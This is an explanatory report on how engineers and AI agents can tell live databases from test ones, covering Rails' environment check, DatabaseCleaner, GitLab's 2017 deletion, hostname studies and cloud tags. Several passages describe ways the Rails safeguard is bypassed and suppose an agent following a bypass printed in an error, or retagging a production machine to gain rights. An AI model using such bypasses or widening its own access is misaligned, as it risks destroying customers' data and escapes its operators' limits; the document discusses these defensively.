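The address in the last command would have been the same with forwarding off, so checking its host and port could not have revealed the target. If the local database had used a different password from the live one, the command would have failed at login. Forwarding a different local port, such as 13306, would also have kept a command sent to 3306 from reaching the live database, and whage now advises against forwarding a local port to the same port number on a production system.

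An agent can check for forwarding by looking up which program is listening on the database port, for example with `lsof -i :3306`. If the program is `ssh`, the database is somewhere else. Counting the rows also helps, because a new database should not contain thousands of patient records.

Even without forwarding, `localhost` means only "this machine". Some small applications run on the same server as their database, so `localhost` is the correct address for the live database. One commenter on Indie Hackers asked the Keepthescore founder whether his production server worked this way.

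### A check that trusts localhost

DatabaseCleaner, a Ruby package that empties tables between tests, uses the database's address to check whether it is safe to run. Its change log dates version 1.7.0 to 19 April 2018, five weeks after the loss at Travis CI, but does not link the two. In that version, *safeguard.rb* contains two checks. One stops the package if ENV, RACK_ENV or RAILS_ENV is "production". The other stops it if DATABASE_URL is set to a value that contains neither `localhost` nor `127.0.0.1`.

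Together, these checks would stop the invented developer who ran tests after lunch, since `db-7.internal` contains neither string. They would not stop someone who had forwarded a port as whage did. They would also miss an address that comes from a settings file, because the package checks only the variable, not the connection it is about to use. The search for `localhost` covers the whole address, so a remote database named `localhost_copy` would pass.

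The address check also causes false alarms. Peterson's disposable test databases were remote and would have failed it. Later versions of DatabaseCleaner accepted hosts ending in `.local`, addresses of SQLite databases (which are files on the same machine), and PostgreSQL addresses with no host. They also added an optional list of permitted addresses.

Developers can turn off the address check by setting the environment variable DATABASE_CLEANER_ALLOW_REMOTE_DATABASE_URL to any value. Even "false" turns it off, because Ruby treats all strings as true.

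### The name that Rails stores in the database

Rails 5 began storing the environment's name in the database itself. Richard Schneeman, or schneems, who wrote the article on RAILS_ENV discussed earlier, proposed the change in January 2016. In his pull request (a proposed change with an explanation), he wrote that developers could accidentally run their tests against production. This was infrequent, but Heroku was receiving a "non-trivial number" of requests to restore databases after it happened, and the losses could be large. He called this anecdotal and gave no figure.

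According to BigBinary, such accidents happened when Heroku customers downloaded all of an application's settings to their own machines to investigate a problem in production, and then ran a command that wiped the live data.

The check works in these steps:

1. A developer runs `rails db:migrate`, which updates the structure of the database. Rails writes the name of the current environment into a small table called `ar_internal_metadata`.
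2. Later, someone runs a destructive task such as `db:drop`, which deletes the database, or `db:schema:load`, which rebuilds its tables. Before starting, Rails reads the stored name from the database it is about to change.
3. If the stored name is on a list called `protected_environments`, Rails stops with a ProtectedEnvironmentError. In version 5.0, the list in Ruby on Rails contains only "production" by default.
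4. If the stored name is not on the list, Rails compares it with the current environment. If they differ, Rails stops with an EnvironmentMismatchError.
5. If they match, the task runs.

With the default list, the results are:

| Name stored in the database | Current environment | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| production | production | ProtectedEnvironmentError |
| production | development | ProtectedEnvironmentError |
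| staging | development | EnvironmentMismatchError |
| staging | staging | The task runs |
| development | development | The task runs |

The second row is the accident that Heroku's customers kept having. In BigBinary's example, the development settings point to a production database, and Rails refuses to load the tables. Checking RAILS_ENV would not have caught the mistake, because it correctly described the laptop. The environment name stored in the database describes the target, and Rails reads it through the same connection that the task will use, so the check also works through a forwarded port.

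### Why the name is in the database

Some developers objected that the change added a table to every database. One of them suggested in *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases* that Rails compare the address it was about to use with the address in the production settings, and ask for confirmation if they matched. This would need no extra table, and the developer expected it to work even when somebody had copied the production credentials into the development settings.

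Schneeman disagreed, arguing that the comparison would miss copied production settings and databases whose address was in DATABASE_URL but not in the settings file. The comparison can work only if the laptop's settings file lists the live address under "production", and a team that keeps its addresses in environment variables may have nothing there to compare. He also pointed out that the new table was smaller than one Rails already used to track migrations. His main reason was that he "wanted a system where you're safe(r) even when you're not being careful."

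Another participant, Matthew, noted that Rails had already released the table and would not support two mechanisms. Replacing it would have required every team to make a change, and avoiding one tiny table was a weak reason for that.

### When the stored name is wrong

A copy of a database includes the stored name. makandra's *How to avoid ActiveRecord::EnvironmentMismatchError on "rails db:drop"* describes a developer who loads a copy of the staging database on a laptop and then tries to delete it. Rails refuses, because the database was "last run in `staging` environment" and the laptop is in development. This is a false alarm, and the error message includes the command that fixes it:

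```
bin/rails db:environment:set RAILS_ENV=development
```

The command replaces the stored name in whichever database Rails is connected to. A developer who often loads copies may get used to running it without checking, and an agent may treat it as the next step because it appears in the output. If Rails is connected to a live database with the wrong stored name, the command removes the last obstacle to deleting that database.

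A live database can contain the wrong environment name. A team might create the database from a copy of the staging one, or a developer might run `rails db:migrate` on a laptop with the live address in its settings. Rails doesn't block migrations as it does destructive tasks, and a migration writes the current environment's name to the database, so the live database would then contain "development". Running `rails db:drop` from that laptop would then pass both tests.

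The check could also fail in a setup like that of 37signals, whose beta servers used the production database. Under Rails 5, a migration run from a beta server would store the name "beta", which is not on the default list of protected environments. A destructive task run from a beta server would then run against customers' data, because the stored and current names match. The team could prevent this by adding "beta" to `protected_environments`.

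Two of Rails' own setup commands wrongly labelled some test databases "development" until October 2017, when *Merge pull request #30579* (Griffin, 2017) fixed the commands. The mistake did not make a test database look like production, but it shows that the stored name can be wrong even when nobody on the team has done anything unusual.

Heroku advises setting RAILS_ENV=production on staging apps, which weakens the check because staging databases then store "production" too. Rails therefore blocks every routine reset of a staging database. The check would still stop a mistaken command on a live database, but developers would see the same error on staging so often that they would need a quick way to bypass it.

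### Getting past the check

Rails provides that quick way in the text of ProtectedEnvironmentError, which includes the instruction to rerun the command with DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK=1 if the developer is sure. This is convenient for someone resetting a staging database, but the text is the same when the database is live. An agent that retries failed commands would see the complete bypass in the error message. If someone exported the variable in the shell to save typing, the check would also be off for later commands.

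Some developers wanted to remove the check altogether. The Ruby Toolbox, a catalog of Ruby packages, lists one called `stub_protected_environments` that disables it. The package's instructions show a developer hitting another error, NoEnvironmentInSchemaError, which Rails raises when it expects a stored environment name and finds none. They recommend installing the package only for development and test, so that production stays protected. But this removes the protection on developers' machines, where the accidents at Heroku started because those machines had the addresses of live databases.

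The check also covers only certain Rails tasks. Hashrocket's *Rails protects production database* shows the code for `db:drop`, which runs the check and then calls a separate task named `drop:_unsafe`. Calling `drop:_unsafe` directly skips the check, as does running a plain SQL command. Even if whage's medical application had used Rails 5, the check would not have run, because the file of DROP TABLE commands went through the MySQL program.

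A test suite can also bypass the check, even though Rails originally added it because of tests. The check runs when the suite rebuilds the database with a Rails task, but not when it empties the tables with a package such as DatabaseCleaner, which sends its own commands to the database. DatabaseCleaner could even delete the stored environment name that the check reads, along with the test data. Its developers later excluded `ar_internal_metadata`, the table that holds the name, from truncation, but GitLab's *Exclude ar_internal_metadata from DB cleaner* reports that a bug was still emptying the table on each cleaning. This slowed GitLab's tests because Rails treated the database as out of date and prepared it again.

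The default has changed little since 2016. CodeTriage's *ActiveRecord::ModelSchema::ClassMethods#protected_environments*, a 2024 copy of the documentation in the Rails code, still lists "production" as the only protected environment. A team that wants the same protection for staging, or for a live system under another name, has to add that environment's name to the list.

### Reading the stored name before a reset

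An agent does not have to wait for a Rails task to run the check. Suppose someone asks it to empty the shop's test database with an SQL command, and the shop uses Rails. It can first read the name through the connection it is about to use:

```
$ psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "SELECT * FROM ar_internal_metadata"
```

If the row for `environment` contains "production", the agent should stop and ask, even if RAILS_ENV is "test" and the host is `localhost`. The database may turn out to be a copy of production or a staging database set up on Heroku's advice, but a short delay to ask does much less harm than losing the orders.

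If the row contains "test" and the address is `localhost:5432/orders_test`, two separate signals point to a test database, and the agent can reasonably go ahead once it has ruled out a forwarded port. A row containing "development" is harder to interpret if the address is `db-7.internal`. The team may keep a shared development database there, or a developer may have run a migration on the live database from a laptop. The agent needs to find out what else uses that server before it deletes anything.

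## Hostnames: GitLab's 2017 deletion, and how reliable host names are

An engineer or agent can know that a server is in production and still delete the wrong data, because a company usually has several production servers. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab deleted most of GitLab.com's live database on `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`, believing he was on `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`. Both servers were in production, `db1` as the primary, which handled all the site's database traffic, and `db2` as the secondary, a copy kept ready to take over if the primary failed.

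### Two production servers

| Host | Environment | Role that evening |
|---|---|---|
| `db1.cluster.gitlab.com` | Production | Primary |
| `db2.cluster.gitlab.com` | Production | Secondary |
| `db1.staging.gitlab.com` | Staging | Held a copy of the live data from 17:20 UTC |

According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the deletion happened while engineers were repairing the secondary database. Heavy load had left it so far behind the primary that it could no longer catch up, so they had to empty its data directory, where PostgreSQL keeps its files, and copy everything from the primary again.

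1. They emptied the directory on db2, as intended, and started the program that makes the copy.
2. The program complained that the primary allowed too few connections. One engineer raised the limit on db1, and had to lower another setting there before PostgreSQL would restart.
3. The program still hung without producing any output. The engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files on db2, and decided to empty the directory again.
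4. He ran the command on db1.

The engineer noticed the mistake within a second or two and stopped the command. The next day, GitLab (2017) reported that only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB was left. The second deletion had been unnecessary, because the copying program normally waits, printing nothing, until the primary starts sending data. Another GitLab engineer said the wait could last up to ten minutes.

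A warning that the server was in production would probably not have stopped him. It would have been true of both servers, and he had a good reason to empty a directory on one of them. But he expected the directory to be almost empty, and he could have checked that:

```
$ hostname -f
db1.cluster.gitlab.com
$ du -sh /var/opt/gitlab/postgresql/data
300G    /var/opt/gitlab/postgresql/data
```

The second command adds up the size of the folder, which on db2 would have been almost nothing. A tired person can misread one digit in a hostname but would find it hard to overlook 300 GB in a folder that is supposed to be empty.

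### What a clearer prompt would have changed

GitLab's team kept public notes during the repair, and *Database Incident* (zph, 2017) is a saved copy of them. In the notes, the team proposed two changes to the prompt, the text that a shell prints before each command: showing the full hostname instead of just `db1`, and coloring the prompt red in production and yellow in staging. GitLab's later list of improvements included a task to make prompts distinguish hosts and environments more clearly.

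The color would have been red on both db1 and db2. The full hostname would have distinguished `db1.cluster` from `db1.staging`, which both shorten to `db1`. Confusing the two was also a real risk, since the engineer had been setting up database servers in staging earlier that day. But the short names `db1` and `db2` already differ, and the full hostnames only add identical text after the digit. A prompt that showed "primary" or "secondary" would have been more likely to prevent this mistake, though it would have to change automatically whenever the servers swapped roles.

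GitLab decided against blocking dangerous commands. It argued that a safer version of `rm`, the delete command, would prevent this kind of accident but not disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. It put most of its effort into faster recovery.

Prompts help agents less than people. The Bash shell prints a prompt only in interactive sessions, so an agent that runs each command in a new non-interactive shell never sees one. The agent can put the expected hostname in the command instead. If the invented shop had a secondary database server called `db-8`, the agent could write:

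```
$ [ "$(hostname)" = "db-8" ] && rm -rf /var/lib/postgresql/data
```

On `db-7` the comparison fails and the shell skips the deletion. The agent still has to find out whether `db-8` really is the secondary.

### The copy in staging

GitLab had several kinds of backup, and almost all of them failed that night. The nightly backup program had been producing nothing because it used the wrong version of PostgreSQL's tools, and a mail server had rejected the warnings about it. Nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers. The engineers couldn't restore the data from the secondary database because they had already emptied it.

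That left the snapshots GitLab took to refresh its staging database. The automatic one was almost 24 hours old, but the engineer had happened to take another at 17:20 for a load test. GitLab copied the staging database back to production, which took around 18 hours because staging used cheap, slow disks. GitLab lost the changes made after 17:20, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

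Deleting "staging" that evening would therefore have done serious harm. An agent asked to free disk space might have deleted the staging database as the safest thing to remove, destroying the copy that GitLab restored from. The snapshot used to make that copy might have survived, but GitLab had nothing else as recent.

The team also had to undo differences between the staging copy and the live database. The refresh removes webhooks, the addresses that GitLab notifies when something happens in a project, so that staging cannot trigger them by accident, and GitLab had to restore them separately. The notes also include a reminder to change an error-reporting setting from staging back to production. Until someone did, an agent that read the setting on the live system would have found a value meant for staging.

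### Cambridge: typing the target's name

The University of Cambridge's loss in March 2019 also involved a GitLab installation. An engineer editing a restore script changed its default target from "test" to "production" by mistake, then ran the script without noticing.

The University of Cambridge's *Data loss incident* (2019), a notice from the day of the loss, wrongly stated that there was no later backup to restore. One had data up to 13:54 that afternoon, minutes before the loss, but staff had been unsure of it because its timestamp was so close to the accident. The live site lost nearly 22 hours of work.

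The University of Cambridge made two changes to the script. It no longer has a default target, so whoever runs it must name one. It then prompts them to type the name of the installation they intend to restore, and stops if this differs from the target given at the start. For example, someone who means to restore the test site but has started the script with "production" would type "test", and the script would stop.

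A similar check could have stopped the deletion at GitLab. If a program on `db1` had asked the engineer which server he meant to empty, he would have typed `db2`, and the program could have refused. The program compares the names itself, whereas a colored prompt works only if someone looks at it.

The check fails if whoever types the name copies it from the command they have just run. An agent could easily do this, because the command is still in its context. The agent should take the name from the original request, such as "restore the test site".

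Cambridge's service was still in alpha at the time, and staff were preparing to move it to beta. Those labels described how finished the service was. People already depended on it for their work, so an agent that took "alpha" to mean non-production would have been wrong.

### What each style of name tells a reader

Most server names follow one of four styles, or a mixture of them.

| Style | Example | What a reader can learn | What remains unknown |
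|---|---|---|---|
| Role and number | `db1`, `web-03` | The machine's job | The environment, and which machine is the primary |
| Environment in the name | `db1.staging.gitlab.com` | The environment its creator intended | Whether it still has that purpose |
| Arbitrary | `lurch`, `helium` | Nothing, without a list of the machines | Both role and environment |
| Machine-generated | `ip-10-0-3-17` | Often a network address | Both role and environment |

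GitLab's host names combine a role and number, such as `db1`, with a second part, `cluster` or `staging`. `cluster` means production, but a newcomer would have to infer that from the contrast with `staging`, or ask. The plain `hostname` command may also print only `db1`, which doesn't show the environment.

Arbitrary names were once standard advice. *Choosing a Name for Your Computer* (Libes, 1990) recommended themes such as colors, flowers or mythical places, because a descriptive name soon stops being accurate. In its example, a manufacturing project named a machine "shop" because it would control equipment on a shop floor. About a year later, five new machines arrived and the original moved to an unrelated project. Libes accepted numbered names only where nobody needs to tell the machines apart, which was not true of GitLab's two database servers.

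Renaming a machine is also harder than it looks. Libes warned that a lot of obscure software will depend on the old name, and that the labels on old backups will no longer match. A team that turns a staging server into the live one therefore has good reason to keep its old name.

An arbitrary name can't mislead an agent much, but some names that seem arbitrary follow a private code. If a team names its production servers after planets and its staging servers after moons, the team knows that `titan` is a staging server, but an outsider can't tell from the name.

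Software generates many hostnames automatically, and cloud providers have their own rules for this. *HLOC* (2017) studied internet routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks, and found that the name contained the address itself for 41% of names in the older address format, IPv4, and 78% in the newer one, IPv6. When measurements confirmed the location of an address-based name, the name often also included a city or region after the address. A server called `ip-10-0-3-17.staging.example.com` would follow the same pattern, so an agent should read the whole name even when the first part is only a number.

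### How common environment words are in public names

Public certificate logs give some idea of how often people put the environment in a hostname. They record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, along with the hostnames each certificate covers. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) extracted every unique hostname from the logs as of 26 April 2018 and counted the labels in front of each registered domain, such as `dev` in `dev.example.com`.

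| Label | Number of hostnames | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| `www` | 61.1 million | 1 |
| `mail` | 14.4 million | 2 |
| `shop` | 303,000 | 8 |
| `dev` | 256,000 | 10 |
| `test` | 249,000 | 12 |
| `api` | 239,000 | 13 |
| `smtp` | 140,000 | 20 |

"Staging" and "prod" are not among the top 20, so each appeared in at most about 140,000 names. "Dev" and "test" were each more common than "prod". This fits the idea that people label the extra copies and give the live site a plain name such as `www` or `shop`. If that habit is common, an unmarked public website is more likely to be live than an unmarked database in the invented company, where a missing label made little difference.

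The count is much weaker evidence about databases, because a server like `db-7.internal` normally has no public certificate and so would not be in the logs. Variants such as `dev-api` or `test2` are separate labels and do not add to the totals for `dev` and `test`. Scheitle and colleagues were studying how much attackers could learn from the logs, and did not check whether a host called `test` was used for testing.

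### How often router names are wrong

Researchers have checked router names much more thoroughly. Network operators often put a city or airport code in a router's name to help them find faults, and researchers use these codes to map the internet. Researchers can test the location in a name from outside, because a signal cannot travel faster than light. If a reply arrives too quickly to have come from the city in the name, the name is wrong.

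In *How DNS Misnaming Distorts Internet Topology Mapping* (2006), Zhang, Ruan and colleagues examined one large American internet provider. They traced routes from 132 machines around the world and compared the router names with the provider's configuration files. Only 0.5% of the addresses had names that pointed to the wrong city. But six of those names created 20 false connections among the 182 on the resulting map (11%), because each name affected every route through its address. Similarly, one wrong hostname in a shared settings file can misdirect everyone who uses the file.

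Zhang and colleagues explain that operators usually enter the names by hand and may not update them when equipment moves. The network works just as well with a wrong name, so the mistake can last until somebody needs to find a fault on that router. The method also missed three wrong names that each gave a neighboring place, a mistake that is harder to detect from outside than an implausible location.

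In *Learning to Extract and Use ASNs in Hostnames*, Luckie, Marder and colleagues (2020) studied another part of router names, the number that identifies the network operating the router. They checked 467 names that disagreed with what the traffic routes suggested against information from the operators. The name was right in 372 cases (80%) and wrong in 95 (20%). Because the sample included only names that conflicted with other evidence, the 20% error rate does not apply to router names in general.

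The errors were concentrated in a few places. At one large provider, 38 of the 42 disputed names were wrong, while at a European provider all four were right. An agent that has found one outdated hostname at a company should therefore be more suspicious of the others there. Names were still useful when combined with other evidence. When Luckie and colleagues' software weighed each disputed name against the traffic routes, it chose correctly in 432 of the 467 cases (92.5%).

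*Learning to Extract Geographic Information from Internet Router Hostnames* (Luckie, Huffaker and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of router names that point to the wrong place. One eBay router had four names, one for each of its connections. Three placed it in Ashburn, Virginia, and the fourth in Las Vegas. The router replied to a machine in Maryland in three milliseconds, which supported Ashburn, so the fourth name was probably left over from another router. A second router, in Eugene, Oregon, had "San Jose" in one of its names because the company at the other end of the cable had supplied that name to describe the company's own router.

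Operators seldom change hostnames. *IP Geolocation through Reverse DNS* (2018) covers 1.24 billion addresses with valid hostnames. Among addresses that had a hostname in both of the years compared, at most 2.2% had a different one in the later year. This could mean that machines rarely change purpose, or that people rarely rename machines whose purpose has changed.

### From routers to servers

Server names can be wrong for the same reasons as router names, since people also choose them by hand and forget to update them. A router's location changes only when someone moves it, but a server can become production when a team directs users to it, without anyone touching the machine, so server names could go out of date more easily. But engineers type server names every day and may notice mistakes sooner. Without knowing which effect is larger, an agent cannot use the 0.5% error rate from one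 internet provider as an estimate for a company's databases.

Server names also often lack the information a reader wants. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) used hostnames to check which countries servers were in. Of 433 measurements, the name confirmed the country in 255. In another 83 the name seemed to contain no location, and in 45 there was no name at all, so the hostname was no help in 30% of cases. The researchers read every name by hand because their software had missed some hints. Some teams may mark environments more or less carefully than locations, but an agent should still expect many server names not to show the environment.

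### Searching names for "prod"

A simple safety rule for an agent might be to treat any host with "prod" in its name as production. The command `grep prod` finds these letters anywhere in a name, and `grep -w prod` finds them only as a separate word. Both make mistakes on ordinary names, as these invented examples show:

| Hostname | Actual use | `grep prod` | `grep -w prod` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `db-prod-1` | Production | Match | Match |
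| `prod2-db` | Production | Match | No match |
| `db-prd-1` | Production | No match | No match |
| `db-nonprod-1` | Test | Match | No match |
| `db-non-prod-1` | Test | Match | Match |
| `db-preprod-1` | Staging | Match | No match |
| `product-search-test` | Test | Match | No match |

The whole-word search avoids `nonprod` and `preprod` but misses `prod2`, because `grep` treats a digit as part of the word. It still matches `non-prod`, where the hyphen makes "prod" a separate word. Substring searches for other environment words also give false matches, because "test" is in "latest", "dev" is in "devices", and "live" is in "delivery".

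Similar accidents are common in router names. Luckie and colleagues point out that "gig" and "eth", which operators use for types of network connection, are also airport codes. *HLOC* looked for known location codes anywhere in a name, and the speed-of-light test ruled out every suggested location for 43% of the IPv4 addresses that replied. In a sample the researchers examined, the usual cause was a chance match with a string such as a company name.

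A complete word can also mean something other than what a reader expects. At a film company, a production is a film, so `production-calendar` might hold shooting schedules, and its test copy might be `production-calendar-test`. At a factory, `production-line-2` could be a simulator for training staff. Libes describes a machine named "up" because it was the only one that accepted updates to a database, which led his colleagues to ask "Is up down?"

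People also use different words for the same thing. In examples from *Learning Regexes to Extract Network Names from Hostnames* (Luckie, Marder and colleagues, 2021), one Verizon network appears in different operators' hostnames as "edgecast", "vdms" and "verizondms". One of those operators still used "ft", for France Telecom, after the company had become Orange. Similarly, a list of environment words may include "prod" and "production" but miss "prd", "live" or a name that only one team uses.

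Software reads locations from hostnames more accurately when it learns each operator's naming habits. Operators often invent their own codes, such as "ash" for Ashburn, even though "ash" is the airport code for Nashua, New Hampshire. Luckie and colleagues built software that works out each operator's pattern from many of its hostnames, and tested it on names from 13 networks. It found the right location for 94.0% of the names that contained a location. HLOC, which applies the same dictionaries to every operator, was right for 73.1%.

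An agent can list a team's hosts before it interprets any one of their names. At GitLab, a search for "prod" would have found neither production database server, and an agent that treated all other names as safe could have deleted data from both. From a list containing `db1.cluster`, `db2.cluster` and `db1.staging`, the agent could have guessed that "cluster" meant production, then asked someone at GitLab whether it did and which of the two servers was the primary.

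## Cloud accounts, projects and resource tags

The hostname `db-7.internal` doesn't include the database's environment, but if the database runs in a cloud, the provider records which account or project it belongs to. That record is more reliable than a hostname because the provider uses it for billing and to control access to the database. An agent still has to find out which account or project the team uses for production.

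### What each container enforces

An AWS account is a boundary for permissions. If a company keeps production and non-production in separate accounts, there is no access between them unless the company explicitly enables it (AWS, 2025). AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* rates the risk of leaving workloads in the same account as high.

Separating environments inside one account takes much more work than using separate accounts. cloudonaut's *Use multiple AWS accounts but keep it simple* lists the rules a team would have to write. Development servers should reach only development storage, the development database should accept traffic only from those servers, and production needs a matching set of rules. Developers still have access to both environments. If the team forgets one rule, a test program may reach live data.

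Google Cloud uses projects in a similar way. By default, resources in one project have no access to resources in another, according to Google Cloud's *Create projects*. But a person with an administrator's role on a folder also has that role on every project inside it, including any production ones. Azure groups resources into subscriptions for billing and permissions. A role on one subscription doesn't apply to another, but a role on a management group applies to every subscription in it.

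Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each cluster has its own control server and permission rules. A cluster can be divided into namespaces, and administrators can limit a person's permissions to one namespace. But unless someone adds network rules, a program in the `staging` namespace can connect to programs in the `production` namespace of the same cluster.

| Container | What it enforces by default | What is only a name |
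|---|---|---|
| AWS account | Other accounts have no access | The account's name, such as `shop-prod` |
| Google Cloud project | Resources in other projects have no access | The project's name, and any environment word in its ID |
| Azure subscription | Roles on other subscriptions do not apply | The subscription's name |
| Kubernetes cluster | Separate control server and permissions | The context name on a developer's laptop |
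| Kubernetes namespace | Two namespaces can reuse a resource's name | The namespace's name |

These boundaries do little to stop an agent that has a login for both sides. If a developer's laptop holds credentials for the production and test accounts, an agent running there can reach either one by switching profiles. AWS will block a test server that tries to open the live database, but it will accept a deletion from an agent using the production profile.

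The context name in Kubernetes needs particular care because it is a nickname in a file on the developer's machine. If a developer names a context `staging` and later points it at the production cluster, `kubectl config current-context` will still print `staging`. The command `kubectl config view --minify` also prints the server's address, which an agent can compare with the team's list of clusters.

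### Names that change and IDs that do not

A Google Cloud project has a name, an ID and a number assigned by Google. The name is free text that the team can edit at any time, and two projects can have the same one. The ID is unique and permanent, and no one can reuse it, even after the project is deleted.

Suppose a team builds the first version of its shop in a project with the ID `shop-trial`, and customers start using it there. The team can rename the project "Shop live", but it can't change the ID. Google's APIs use the ID, not the name, and the ID also appears in the names of many other resources, so an agent will mostly see the outdated `shop-trial`.

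A bucket, the container for files in AWS's storage service S3, also can't be renamed, according to AWS's *FAQ* on naming data stores. A bucket with `dev` in its name keeps that name even if a live application comes to depend on its files.

Companies also divide their projects differently. Foremast's *GCP Environments*, the documentation for a deployment tool, describes companies with one project per environment, some with one per team and environment, and some with no naming convention. Foremast therefore ignores project names and relies on each company to put the environment in a label called `cloud_env`.

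### One production database under several naming schemes

Microsoft gives the most complete naming pattern of the three large providers. Its list of components for an Azure name includes the environment, with `prod`, `dev`, `qa`, `stage` and `test` as examples. GitHub's *Azure Resource Naming Conventions (CAF)*, a set of instructions for coding assistants, orders the components as resource type, workload, environment, region and instance number. The two differ on small points, such as whether to write the same region as `westeu` or `westeurope`.

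AWS gives separate naming advice for accounts, S3 buckets and resources in general. AWS's *Basic organization* uses the example account names `workload-b-prod`, `workload-b-test` and `workload-b-dev`. AWS's *Naming Amazon S3 buckets in your data layers* puts the environment after the company, data layer, region and account number. For resources in general, AWS's *Resource Naming and Tagging* refers readers to its tagging guide. According to the blog post *My Quest To Finding the Perfect AWS Resource Naming Scheme*, an archived edition of that guide contained a naming pattern, with the example `prod.public-az1.subnet`, but the current edition has none.

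Google Cloud's rules for project IDs cover length and permitted characters but don't set aside part of the ID for the environment. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the project is `our-project-123` and "prod" appears only in a label.

Cloud Posse publishes modules for building cloud systems. In its *Decide on regional naming scheme*, the "environment" field of a name holds a code for the region, and the "stage" field holds `prod`. *Naming scheme*, on olavrb's personal site, shortens Microsoft's environment names to three letters.

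The invented shop's production database would have these names, assuming that it runs in western Europe:

| Scheme | Name of the database | Where the environment appears |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's account names | `orders`, in the account `shop-prod` | In the account's name |
| AWS's archived pattern | `prod.orders.database` | First, as an abbreviation |
| Microsoft's pattern for Azure | `psql-shop-prod-westeurope-001` | Third, as an abbreviation |
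| Google Cloud, with an environment tag | `orders`, in the project `shop-482` | In the tag, as the full word "production" |
| Cloud Posse | `acme-web-ew3-prod-orders` | Fourth, in the field called "stage" |
| olavrb | `shop-prd-weeu-01-psql` | Second, as three letters |
| A one-letter code (invented) | `shop-p-orders` | Second, as `p` |

Under two of these schemes, the database is just named `orders`, because the account name or the project's tag already gives the environment. But a connection string usually includes neither, so an agent that reads only the connection string sees no environment label, even when the company has labeled its environments well.

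Shorter codes save space but are easier to misread. In olavrb's two-letter version, production is `pd` and preproduction is `pp`, which differ by one letter. A lone `p` could also stand for "preview" or "pilot", and an agent would need to see the other names the team uses to know which meaning applies.

The same word can also mean different things in different fields. AWS uses "raw", "stage" and "analytics" for layers of a data store, where "stage" means partly processed data, so a production bucket named in its format could be called `shop-stage-euwest3-12345-prod`. An agent that reads the "environment" field in Cloud Posse's scheme would get `ew3`, a region.

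Even organizations that use the same words for environments put them in different positions. NYU's *AWS S3 Bucket Naming Convention* puts the environment second, as in `nyu-dev-edm-learninganalytics-data`, while the University of Illinois Chicago puts `Prod`, `Test` or `Dev` last. The university also warns against enforcing a naming rule automatically, because a strict rule could block Azure services that need to create resources with their own names. A company that follows its convention carefully may therefore still have resources that do not fit it.

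### How tags work on each cloud

Teams can usually change a resource's tags after creating it, so tags can reflect changes in a system's purpose better than permanent names can. AWS (2023) describes a tag as a key with an optional value, so a database on AWS can have the key `Environment` with no value.

Google Cloud has two kinds of annotation, tags and labels. Its *Tags overview* explains that an administrator must define a tag's key and values before anyone can attach the tag, whereas people can attach labels without defining them first.

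| | Free text? | Do resources inherit it from their container? | Does capitalization matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS tag | Yes | No | Yes, in keys and values |
| Google Cloud tag | No, an administrator defines the choices | Yes | An administrator fixes the spelling in advance |
| Google Cloud label | Yes | No | Only lowercase is allowed |
| Azure tag | Yes | No, unless a policy copies it | In values, but not in keys |

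Tag keys on AWS are case-sensitive, so `Environment` and `environment` are different keys. AWS's *Tagging your Amazon resources* uses the example of the key `Environment` with the value `Production`. An agent that searches only for that tag will miss a database tagged `environment=production`. A database can even carry both `Environment=dev` and `environment=prod`, perhaps because two teams or scripts tagged it. AWS's *Best practices and strategies* advises companies to capitalize tags the same way for every type of resource.

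An empty search result on AWS is weak evidence, because the team may have used `env`, `Env` or `Stage` as the tag key. The agent should read all the tags on the database it is about to change.

Companies can also make tags compulsory. Microsoft's *Azure resources naming convention and tagging* shows that an Azure policy can require a tag whenever someone creates a resource, resource group or subscription. Google Cloud can refuse to create a project or virtual machine without a required tag. Its list of supported resources includes the AlloyDB database service but not Cloud SQL, which runs ordinary PostgreSQL and MySQL databases, though a Cloud SQL database can still inherit its project's tag. None of these rules can check that the tag is correct, and someone in a hurry may pick any value that is accepted.

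### Inherited tags

Inheritance lets a team tag thousands of resources at once. If an administrator attaches `environment: development` to a folder on Google Cloud, every project in the folder and everything in those projects inherits the tag. Attaching `environment: test` to one project replaces the inherited value there. If somebody later removes the `test` tag, the project goes back to `development`.

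Inherited tags can mislead an agent when a system goes live without moving to another folder. Suppose customers start using the shop's trial project while it is still in the development folder. Its database still inherits the tag `environment: development`. Someone attached that tag to the folder, perhaps years before the database existed, and nobody ever decided that this database was for development.

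When access rules depend on a tag, Google recommends setting a safe default value for it at the top of the organization. For an environment tag, the safe default would be "production". An agent would then treat a database that nobody tagged as live and ask an unnecessary question. If the default were "development", the missing tag could lead the agent to delete live data.

### Tags that control access

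Tags can also control access. In Google Cloud's example, a company gives its developers administrator rights over virtual machines tagged `env: dev`. When a machine is promoted to production, an administrator changes its tag to `env: prod`, and the developers lose their rights over that machine.

The rights don't disappear immediately, because Google says tag changes usually take effect within two minutes but can take up to seven. During that time, an agent with a developer's credentials might read `env: prod` and still have permission to delete the machine. The agent should not take that permission as a sign that the deletion is acceptable.

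In the same example, an agent with permission to attach tags could put `env: dev` on a production machine and give the whole developer group control of it. The agent might do this with good intentions, for instance to fix a tag it believes is wrong, or because a command failed and the error pointed to the access rule. Google requires specific roles for managing and attaching tags, and a company that uses tags to control access has good reason to withhold those roles from its agents.

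### Google's environment tag

Google Cloud now encourages companies to mark each project's environment with a tag whose key is `environment`. The web console then shows a badge beside the project's name in the menu where people choose a project. Google has fixed the values that produce one. Each value in this table also works with a capital first letter, except `qa`, whose other form is `QA`:

| Badge | Short values | Longer values |
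|---|---|---|
| Prod | `prod` | `production` |
| Dev | `dev` | `development` |
| Test | `test`, `qa` | `testing`, `quality assurance` |
| Staging | `stage` | `staging` |

Common alternatives such as `prd`, `live` and `PROD` are not on the list, so a production project with one of those values would have no badge. If a project has one environment tag from its folder and another of its own, the badge uses the project's own tag.

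The badge helps people more than agents, because an agent that works from the command line never sees the console. The fixed spelling helps both. Google documents the key `environment` and these values, so an agent that finds them on a project doesn't have to guess what a local abbreviation means.

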